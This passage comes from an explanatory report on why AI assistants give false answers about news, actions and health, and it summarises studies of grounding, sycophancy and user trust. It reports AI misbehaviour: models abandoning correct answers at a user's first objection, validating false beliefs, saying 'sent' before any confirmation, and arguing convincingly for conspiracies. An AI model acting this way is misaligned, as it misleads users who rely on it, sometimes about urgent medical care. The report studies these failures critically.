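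Replies to questions about changing events had the most problems. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its results from the two tests show a rough trend. The share of replies with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue it on a rolling basis. The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

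Other organisations have tested newer assistants, with different questions and standards. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In January, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28 per cent of the time (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). These tests concentrate on contested subjects, where false material is common, so the rates should be higher than for questions about the news in general.

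Full Fact's August 2026 analysis lists individual errors, several of them about when something happened. Three versions of Gemini and ChatGPT all said that a video of a September 2025 march in London showed a different march in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got this wrong after Full Fact wrote about the video, when a search could in principle have found the correction. Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. These examples show that current assistants make such mistakes, but not how often.

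For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact also asked leading chatbots the same ordinary questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions in detail. Many answers were accurate, but the errors included old policies and figures given as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a chatbot's answer changed from one day to the next.

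### Why a search can return the wrong answer

Retrieval makes a reply depend on what other people have published, including their mistakes and lies. Euronews (2025) described a study in which researchers asked chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. According to the study, the claim came from a fabricated report that imitated a Romanian news site and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to sites in the Pravda network, which spreads Russian propaganda. The replies were false even though the pages they cited may well have supported them. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a further case.

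Breaking news is especially difficult because there are few pages to compare, and they often repeat one another. Suppose that a first report of an event has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If three reporters each make the same check independently, the chance that all three are wrong is

$$0.1^3=0.001$$

If one page has a 0.1 chance of being wrong and two others copied it, the chance that all three are wrong is still 0.1. A model that finds three matching pages may have no way to tell whether they were copied or written independently. Reporters correct early accounts as they learn more, but the first versions can stay online and keep appearing in searches.

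Some assistants also lack access to some of the best pages. The BBC tells AI companies' software not to collect its pages and has threatened legal action against companies that collect them without permission. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. GPT-5 and Claude still answered most questions correctly from other pages, but their users depended on second-hand accounts of the BBC's reporting.

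Language models now also write some of the pages that models retrieve. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers that found about 9 per cent of new articles were partly or wholly AI-generated, usually without disclosure and most often in small local papers. If a model invents a detail in a local article, another model can later retrieve it as evidence.

One remedy is to search a smaller collection that people maintain. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* calls a curated database the most promising current approach to automated fact-checking. But somebody has to keep it up to date, cover many subjects and deal with conflicting evidence. A database of pharmacy hours is easier to maintain than one of world events, because each pharmacy can enter its own hours. If a pharmacy posts its new hours only on its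 door, neither kind of search will find them.

### Clocks, databases and cameras

Tools and sensors can supply facts that nobody has written down. Their output becomes part of the model's input, as a retrieved page does, but each of these sources leaves part of the grounding problem unsolved.

| Input | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The present date and time | What has happened since training |
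| Calendar | What somebody planned | Whether they did it |
| Pharmacy's database | The hours on record | Whether the record is up to date |
| Camera | What is in view now | What happened earlier or out of view |
| Robot's grip sensor | Whether it is holding something | Whether it is the right thing |

A clock is the simplest of these tools. Suzgun and colleagues put the date in each question, so their chatbots didn't need a clock, but people rarely include the date in ordinary use.

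Images need more care, because a picture doesn't show where it came from. Full Fact reported that ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini identified an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro described real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. A live camera connected to the assistant avoids part of this problem because the system has a record of which device produced the image and when, which isn't guaranteed for a photograph that a user uploads.

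Sensors can also give wrong readings or become disconnected. If a camera fails, the software should put an error message in the model's input instead of leaving a gap, because the model may otherwise answer as if it had seen an image. OpenAI's o3 model often did this in the company's tests with missing images.

### Reporting what an action did

When an assistant acts, the evidence that the action worked has to come from outside the model. For a prescription request, a reliable sequence is:

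1. The model produces a request in a fixed format.
2. Ordinary software sends it to the pharmacy's system.
3. That system returns a confirmation number or an error.
4. The software places the result in the model's input.
5. The model writes its reply to the customer.

If the model writes "I have sent your request" before step 4, it is only predicting that the request will succeed. Developers can prevent this by having the software show a "sent" message only after it receives a confirmation number. The wording should also match what the confirmation proves. A number from the pharmacy's server shows that the request arrived, but not that anyone has prepared the tablets.

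Sometimes no result comes back. The request may have failed, or it may have arrived and only the confirmation was lost. Sending it again could create a duplicate order, so the assistant should first check the pharmacy's system. If that doesn't settle the matter, the assistant can accurately say that it tried to send the request but can't confirm that it arrived.

Robots that use language models work in a similar loop. The model receives an instruction, camera images and readings such as the position of the arm. It chooses an action, a controller moves the robot, and the model receives new images and readings. Harnad's objection to simply attaching a camera has a practical version here, because the system still has to work out which box in view the person asked for.

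Robotics researchers usually report the share of attempts in which a robot completes a task. A high share shows that the system can turn instructions and images into suitable movements, at least for the objects and rooms in the test, but not that the robot's statements about its actions are true. Suppose a robot fetches the right box in 90 of 100 attempts and says "done" every time. Ten of its reports are false. If it first checks the box's label with a camera, and the check catches eight of the ten failures and wrongly rejects none of the successes, the robot says "done" 92 times and is wrong twice. The share of false reports falls from 10 to about 2 per cent, although the robot is no better at fetching boxes.

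## How false statements survive in conversation

Better search and sensors lead to fewer false statements in an assistant's replies, but some will remain. The harm each one does depends partly on the rest of the conversation. The user may question it, the model may correct it, or both may carry on as though it were true. People have well-practised ways of catching misunderstandings in conversation, and researchers have compared models' behaviour with these habits.

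### How people establish common ground

Clark and Brennan divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents something, and the other then gives evidence of having understood it. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "right", a relevant reply, or just continued attention.

In an invented phone call, a customer asks the Mill Street pharmacist, "Can I collect it at half past five?" The pharmacist asks, "Your prescription, you mean?" (*clarification*). When the customer says yes, the pharmacist says, "Right" (*acknowledgement*), and then, "We're open until six. Sorry, the shop is, but the dispensing counter closes at five" (*repair*). The customer replies, "Okay, before five then", which acknowledges the correction and shows that the customer understood it.

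These acts take effort, and speakers try to keep their joint effort low. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people repeatedly pick out shapes that were hard to describe. One speaker first compared a shape to a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the sixth round, "the ice skater" was enough. Common ground lets people leave things out, so a mistake in it also soon goes unmentioned. If the customer and the pharmacist both wrongly believe that the counter closes at six, neither has any reason to mention the time again.

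A typed chat also lacks some of the evidence people rely on, such as a puzzled look or a hesitation, but it leaves a record the user can reread.

### How often models check their understanding

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three grounding acts: clarifications, acknowledgements and follow-up questions. A clarification is meant to prevent a misunderstanding of something already said, while a follow-up question asks for more information. You can usually tell the two apart by putting "O.K." in front, which sounds natural before a follow-up question ("O.K., is it a repeat prescription?") but odd before a clarification ("O.K., your prescription, you mean?").

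The researchers took 100 human conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and appeals for charitable donations. They gave GPT-3.5 each conversation up to every point where the supporter, teacher or persuader had written a message, and had it write the next message instead. GPT-4 then classified the human and GPT-3.5 messages, after scoring 0.89 out of 1 on messages the researchers had labelled themselves.

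| Share of messages | Emotional support | English lessons | Appeals for donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions, people | 27.9% | 12.0% | 8.2% |
| Follow-up questions, GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 11.6% | 1.7% |
| Acknowledgements, people | 12.9% | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| Acknowledgements, GPT-3.5 | 1.1% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| Clarifications, people | 3.1% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Clarifications, GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |

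Shaikh and colleagues put the average shortfall at 77.5 per cent, although the nine reductions in these figures average about 73 per cent. In one English lesson, a learner wrote that she led her class, much like a president or mayor. The teacher asked whether she meant a head girl. Given the same conversation, GPT-3.5 congratulated her and said that leading a class is a big responsibility. Its reply was friendly but, unlike the teacher's question, would not have revealed a misunderstanding.

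GPT-3.5 also tended to use these acts at different points from people. To measure this, Shaikh and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of messages on which two sources agree, $p_o$, for the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The highest value for any act in any collection was 0.26, and the values for clarification were all close to 0.

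The comparison is somewhat unfair to models. Shaikh and colleagues counted an acknowledgement only if the message did nothing else, so they counted a person's "I see" but not a chatbot's "I understand" at the start of a long paragraph. A question can also be appropriate at more than one point in a conversation. But neither objection explains why GPT-3.5 almost never asked for clarification. Failing to ask matters most when users don't know which details are relevant, as when patients describe their symptoms.

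### The suspected role of preference training

Shaikh and colleagues suspected that post-training was partly responsible, because it teaches models to carry out instructions directly. A labeller comparing single replies may find a question to the user less helpful than an immediate answer, even if the question would have led to a better answer two messages later.

To test this, they compared two versions of Mistral, an open model, on the emotional-support conversations. One was trained only on example replies, and the other was trained further on pairs of better and worse replies. They also added instructions to GPT-3.5's prompt to encourage grounding.

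| Source of the messages | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, example replies only | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral, with preference training | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, with added instructions | 42.3% | 2.5% | 1.2% |

They conclude that preference training erodes grounding, which is plausible, but this experiment only partly supports it. After preference training, follow-up questions became less common and acknowledgements became more common. Agreement with people about where to use each of the three acts fell slightly, but the drops could be due to chance.

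The added instructions made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions more often than people did, but it still seldom asked what somebody meant. Shaikh and colleagues warn that constant checking irritates users, and GPT-5.1 Thinking later checked too often. The rates for 2023 models therefore can't show how often current assistants ask, or whether they ask too little or too much.

### How an early error becomes part of the conversation

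When a chat continues, the software normally puts the earlier messages back into the model's input. If $u_1,\dots,u_t$ are the user's messages and $y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}$ the model's earlier replies, the probability of the next reply is

$$\pi(y_t \mid u_1,y_1,\dots,u_{t-1},y_{t-1},u_t;\theta)$$

If an assistant guesses in its first reply that a pharmacy is open until 6, that sentence becomes part of the input for every later reply. Labels in the input show that the assistant produced the sentence, but nothing shows that the hour was a guess.

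Most documents don't contradict themselves, so training teaches a model to continue in agreement with earlier text. In the made-up figures for the pharmacy, "6" had a probability of 0.5. Once "open until 6" is in the conversation, that might rise to 0.95, even though no new information has come from the pharmacy. If the user then asks, "So six, then?", a "Yes" confirms very little. Asking again in a new conversation is a better test because the first answer is no longer in the input.

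The error can also spread to statements that look quite different. If the user asks whether there is time to go home first, the model may calculate that, with a ten-minute walk, the user can set off as late as 5:50. The arithmetic is correct, but the advice is wrong because it relies on the false time of 6:00. Each further step adds another sentence that fits the rest, and a careful plan can make the false time look more reliable than it is.

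False statements from the user can survive in the same way. Suppose the user writes, "The pharmacy's open until six, so should I go after work?" and the assistant replies by planning the trip. On Clark and Brennan's account, a relevant reply is evidence that the listener has accepted what came before, even if it does not explicitly confirm the closing time. The user can reasonably conclude that the assistant knows the pharmacy's hours and agrees, when the assistant's only information about them is the user's own message.

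Models often accept details this way, as they did with the altered news questions in Suzgun and colleagues' tests and the made-up terms in *PHANTOMBENCH*.

A pharmacist who gives the wrong closing time can correct it because the real one is on the door. An assistant can do the same if it runs a search during the conversation, but its input then contains both the wrong time and the new listing, and either can influence its answer. Developers could reduce this problem by having the software label each earlier claim with its source, so that the assistant could distinguish a time from the pharmacy's listing from a guess.

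### What happens when the user disagrees

A user's objection gives the model a second chance to correct an error. The University of Arizona's *Study* describes tests of this in seven models that are now old. The researchers measured how readily each model reaffirmed a false statement that the user kept repeating, how it responded to increasingly argumentative prompts, and whether it corrected its errors on a second attempt.

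Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, corrected every error when they had another opportunity. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm repeated misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more susceptible on obscure topics, presumably because their training data included less text that could counter the user's claim. Some models also alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, which the researchers call "reverberation", so the answer a user took away depended on when the conversation stopped.

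DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, but mainly because it tended to reply sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret those replies. Its ranking is therefore weak evidence of how easily a user could change its answers.

The same willingness to change can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. UNESCO and University College London tested this on climate science, a well-documented subject. The best models answered 88 to 96 per cent of textbook questions correctly. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and made-up evidence. Every model gave way, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

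*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any evidence.

For comparison, the models' average accuracy was 88.6 per cent in English and 78.3 per cent in Swahili. A user's disagreement lowered accuracy about three times as much as switching from English to Swahili, although the two drops were measured in different tests. The models had answered correctly before the user disagreed, so missing knowledge can't explain the fall.

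Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) quotes Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author on the report, who considers AI "weak and fallible" because it gives up correct answers so easily. Her judgment of the climate answers is fair, but an assistant that never changed its answer would be no better, since users are sometimes right. For example, a user who disputes a shop's closing time may be standing outside its locked door.

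How far an objection should move a model depends on how much more often people object to wrong answers than to right ones. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{objection})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{objection}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose that users object to 10 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so that an objection divides the odds that an answer is right by six. A claim about climate that was 99 per cent likely to be right is still 94 per cent likely after an objection, and the model should keep to it. A guess about a pharmacy's hours that was 80 per cent likely to be right falls to 40 per cent, and the model should withdraw it. If the user then repeats the objection without adding anything, the odds should barely change, because someone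 who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not the answer was right.

The climate results are a long way from this rule, since bare disagreement about settled science was enough to change many answers. The cost to users depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a user challenges every answer, and the model abandons a share $a$ of its right answers and corrects a share $b$ of its wrong ones, then accuracy goes from $A$ to

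$$A'=A(1-a)+(1-A)\,b$$

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and, when challenged, corrects every error, as four of the Arizona models did. If it also abandons a third of its right answers, roughly the loss in the climate tests, its accuracy falls to 70 per cent. If such a model abandons more than about one right answer in nine, asking "Are you sure?" after every answer lowers its accuracy, even though it corrects all its mistakes.

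Tests of sycophancy mostly script the user's side of the conversation. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), for example, uses only automated exchanges over factual multiple-choice questions. Real users may object less often, or may give reasons that a script leaves out, so a fall of 31 to 35 points does not show how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

A chatbot's tone may affect how readily it accepts a user's false statements. University of Oxford researchers found that chatbots trained to sound warmer and more empathetic were up to 30 per cent less accurate and 40 per cent more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to the OECD's *Study Finds Warmer AI Chatbots Make More Mistakes and Spread Misinformation* (2026). A developer who adjusts only a chatbot's tone could therefore also change its accuracy.

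### Why users believe false answers

Someone who already knows the subject can often catch an error immediately. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written. The summary reported that poetry improves memory by 27 per cent. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in community workshops, and did not examine memory. The summary also gave the wrong year of publication.

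Illingworth noticed the error because the paper was his. He points out that a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked, and that he could not have caught the error from the summary alone if someone else had written the paper. People usually ask about things they don't know, so the users who most need an answer are often the least able to tell whether it is correct.

Readers can judge a human writer's reliability partly from the writing itself. A person who gives an exact percentage usually has a source for it, and someone who knows little about a subject often writes about it vaguely or clumsily. A language model can produce an exact figure in a polished sentence without a source for the figure or knowledge of the subject. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* compares the ways people judge more familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to those methods.

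A conversational style makes false answers more credible. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, received a false answer in a more or less conversational style, and rated the chatbot's credibility. Those who received the more conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was as wrong as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

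Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational manner weakens people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition and judgment. Sundar adds that a reply to someone's exact question seems tailored to them. The experiment is good evidence that style alone can make people more likely to believe an answer, because the style varied while the answers were false in both versions. But each person asked only one question, so the experiment can't show whether the effect wears off after people catch a chatbot giving false answers a few times.

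Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people using chatbots to search for information and found that a warm manner increased reliance by making them agree more often with incorrect answers. Together with the Oxford result, this suggests that warmth may lead chatbots to produce more false answers and users to accept more of them.

Longer exchanges can also change what people believe. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared conversations in which GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory with conversations in which it argued against one. People gave higher ratings to the version that argued for the conspiracy, and it raised their trust in AI more. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less able to create false beliefs. A later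 corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs, but that requires somebody to notice the false belief and arrange the correction.

### Well-placed trust

Trust in an assistant is well placed when a user's reliance on its answers rises and falls with their accuracy. High trust is not a fault in itself, and low trust is not an achievement. A simple measure compares how often the user relies on true answers with how often they rely on false ones:

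$$D=P(\text{rely}\mid\text{true})-P(\text{rely}\mid\text{false})$$

Suppose that four people each receive the same 100 answers, of which 80 are true and 20 are false.

| User | True answers relied on | False answers relied on | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes half, at random | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Checks the doubtful ones | 76 | 4 | 0.75 |

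People who believe every answer, no answers, or a random half all have a $D$ of zero, because none of them can tell true answers from false ones. Someone who believes every answer acts on 20 false ones. Believing none avoids that mistake but means rejecting 80 true answers, which could include a correct closing time or a correct warning about two medicines. Someone who believes a random half makes both kinds of mistake.

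A confident false reply may also persuade a user to give up a true belief, and an older user may come to doubt their own memory.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers, answers with minor hallucinations and answers with major ones, either with or without a warning about possible inaccuracies. Including genuine answers made it possible to distinguish healthy doubt from general distrust, since both reduce belief in false answers. A warning that improves people's judgment should lower belief in the false answers and leave belief in the genuine ones about the same.

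### Warnings, checking and stated uncertainty

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. Liao and Sundar tested an icon that gave this kind of warning and found that it did not reduce trust by itself. Other participants had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which some had to click before going on and others could skip. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were also less likely to accept false claims.

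People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, which would make the optional button look more effective than it is. The compulsory version partly avoids this problem, because everyone in that group had to click. A more serious limitation is that every answer in the experiment was false. Without true answers as well, the experiment can't show whether the button improved people's judgment or made them doubt whatever they had just read.

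A fixed notice is unlikely to produce well-placed trust. It appears beside both true and false answers, so it can't help users tell them apart. At most, it can make users believe every answer less, which moves them from the first row of the table towards the second.

Nearly half of the participants who could verify did so, compared with the quarter of ChatGPT users in Reeves's article who say they click through to sources. An experiment and a survey aren't directly comparable, but the difference fits the idea that people check more when checking takes one click on a prominent button. Yazan and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because people kept relying on the chatbot even with fact-checking tools available. Whether they verified depended on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so.

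Neither habit makes much sense, because the value of checking depends on the question. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, a wrong answer would cost $H$, and checking costs $c$ and always reveals an error, then it pays to check when

$$(1-p)H>c$$

Illingworth estimates that finding the original source for a claim takes him about two minutes. If a wasted walk to the pharmacy takes 20 minutes, checking its opening hours is worthwhile whenever the stated hours are less than 90 per cent likely to be right. Even slight doubt would justify checking a drug dose, whereas a film's running time would almost never be worth checking.

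Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. This may be partly because careful people consult more sources. A second chatbot is probably more useful for checking a news story than for checking one shop's hours, since models tend to lack the same rare facts.

The user needs some idea of $p$ to decide what to check, and the assistant could provide it by stating its uncertainty. Suppose the perfectly calibrated assistant from the earlier example answers 100 questions and gets 23 wrong. A user who has time to check 30 answers and picks them at random will find about 7 of the errors. If the assistant marks the 30 answers in which it has only 50 per cent confidence, the user can check those instead and find 15. The user thus finds more than twice as many errors with the same effort, and still benefits from the answers that the assistant was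 sure of.

Expressions of uncertainty help users only if the assistant sounds less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Adding "I may be wrong" to every reply is no more informative than a fixed disclaimer. An assistant that sounds equally certain about everything, as preference training may encourage, leaves users to guess which statements are reliable. If a sycophantic model sounds less certain whenever the user disagrees, its wording reflects the user's doubts, not how likely it is to be wrong.

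Stated uncertainty also can't reveal an error that the model has no evidence against, such as an outdated closing time learned from several old pages. The assistant might mark a film's running time as doubtful but give the closing time without qualification, and the user would then check the running time instead of the closing time.

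## Health advice

A person who asks a chatbot what to do about a bad headache runs into most of these problems at once. The model can't examine them. It has their medical history only if they type it in or connect their records, and it may not know which services are open nearby, or even which country they are in. A doctor also starts an appointment without some of this information, but knows what to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's account matched their final diagnosis. In a chat, the user has to supply that account, usually without knowing which details matter.

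A made-up example shows how much one detail can change the risk. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people with a severe headache have bleeding around the brain, and that the pain began suddenly for 8 of those 10 and for 40 of the other 990. If a user tells a model only "I have a terrible headache", the risk of bleeding is 1 in 100. If the user adds that the pain came on within seconds, the risk is 1 in 6 (8 of 48). Advice to rest in a dark room would suit most of the 1,000 people but could be fatal for someone whose pain began suddenly.

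### An experiment with 1,298 people

The best evidence on what happens when the public consults chatbots comes from an Oxford-led experiment, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario could indicate.

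Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, another used one based on Llama 3, and a third used one based on Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The fourth could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as though the symptoms were their own, then chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group gave 600 responses.

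The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of doing so. The models alone chose the right action in 56.3 per cent of cases. People using them chose it in less than 44.2 per cent, which was no better than the control group.

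| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a user | Chose the right action, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full scenario. Users' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. More than half of the loss therefore happened after a relevant condition had appeared on the user's screen.

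Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to cover.

The models made mistakes of their own. In one conversation, a model recommended calling a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

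Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

Testing the models without people would not have revealed this. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, even where people using the models scored below 20 per cent on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real people. How often they did so in each scenario showed no relation to how often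 real participants did.

The participants were not ill, and each received £2.25 to work from a written description. Real patients might do better with the models, because a person in pain has more reason to persist, or worse, because they would have no written list of symptoms to copy. The experiment is strong evidence that these three models did not help people more than an ordinary web search, and weaker evidence about how real patients fare.

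### What newer models have shown

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them will do better. Newer evidence suggests that developers can recover much of the information users leave out by having the model ask the questions.

Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a Gemini chatbot. One version let the user steer the conversation, as most chatbots do. Two asked doctors' standard questions about when a symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own follow-up questions. Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses, and the list counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was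 among the first five.

The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6 per cent more accurate than the one that did not. Accuracy was 77.5 per cent with the doctors' standard questions and 72.1 per cent with questions the model chose itself, a gap that could be due to chance. All the versions used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was well behind the best models when the study ended in April 2026, so the improvement came from the way it conducted the conversation.

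For 517 of the participants, doctors read the same conversations and wrote their own lists. When only one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about 72 per cent of the time. The doctors could not examine anyone or ask their own questions, so this does not show that the system is better than a doctor's appointment. The diagnosis counted as right was the one participants said a clinician had given them. Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the list, whereas most of the loss in the Oxford experiment came after the model had made its suggestions.

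Researchers disagree more sharply about how well chatbots judge urgency. In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on scenarios written by clinicians. It underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies, advising an assessment within 24 to 48 hours when the person needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario included family or friends playing down the symptoms. The odds of a shift were 11.7 times as high, but because there were few of these cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3.7 to 36.6. This form of the tendency to agree with users is dangerous because a worried patient may well repeat a relative's reassurance.

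Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The model had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. They tested five newer models on an asthma emergency, 25 times with the lettered options and 25 times without.

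| Model | Sent the patient to emergency care, lettered options | Sent the patient to emergency care, own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is a convincing reason not to treat 51.6 per cent as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, but it offers little reassurance about safety. Across 17 scenarios written in patients' language, the models judged the urgency correctly only 70.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.6 per cent under exam conditions. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the restrictions from Ramaswamy's original prompts, some models improved and others got worse. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health, and they used language models to write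 the scenarios and classify the free-text replies.

They also argue that real use probably goes better than their test because a longer conversation clears up ambiguity. But participants in the Oxford experiment could send as many messages as they liked, and most still chose the wrong action.

### Invented tests and invented drugs

Patients often ask questions that rest on a mistake. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects 1,103 patient questions that doctors had to answer by redirecting a false assumption, and finds 1,875 such assumptions in them. Researchers test how models handle such mistakes by planting a falsehood in a medical question, much as Jung and Gonen did with made-up terms.

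*Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 short clinical cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. The models elaborated on the made-up detail in 50 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Adding an instruction designed to reduce hallucination lowered the average from 66 to 44 per cent, and the rate for GPT-4o from 53 to 23 per cent. Making the models always choose the most likely next token did not significantly help, which suggests that the elaborations were not caused by randomness in choosing tokens.

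Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the made-up detail 65 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-4o. When they added a single warning to the prompt, the rate fell to 7.67 per cent. GPT-5 could evidently reject most of the made-up details, but usually didn't unless its input prompted it to. Patients rarely add such a warning, but the company running a health chatbot can. A full evaluation of the warning would also measure how often it makes a model doubt a real medical test or disease.

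Some of these false answers come from the endings of drug names. Generic drug names have standard international endings that indicate the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a type of antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about made-up names such as "dimicillin", which combine a meaningless beginning with a real ending. Models often described dimicillin as an antibiotic. They were more cautious about "dimiglimto", which has the same beginning but a meaningless ending. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, did worst, often accepting even names like dimiglimto as drugs.

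Mo and colleagues then asked how much of what a model produces about real drugs also comes from the ending. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct definition after each name. For ampicillin, a real antibiotic, the measure is

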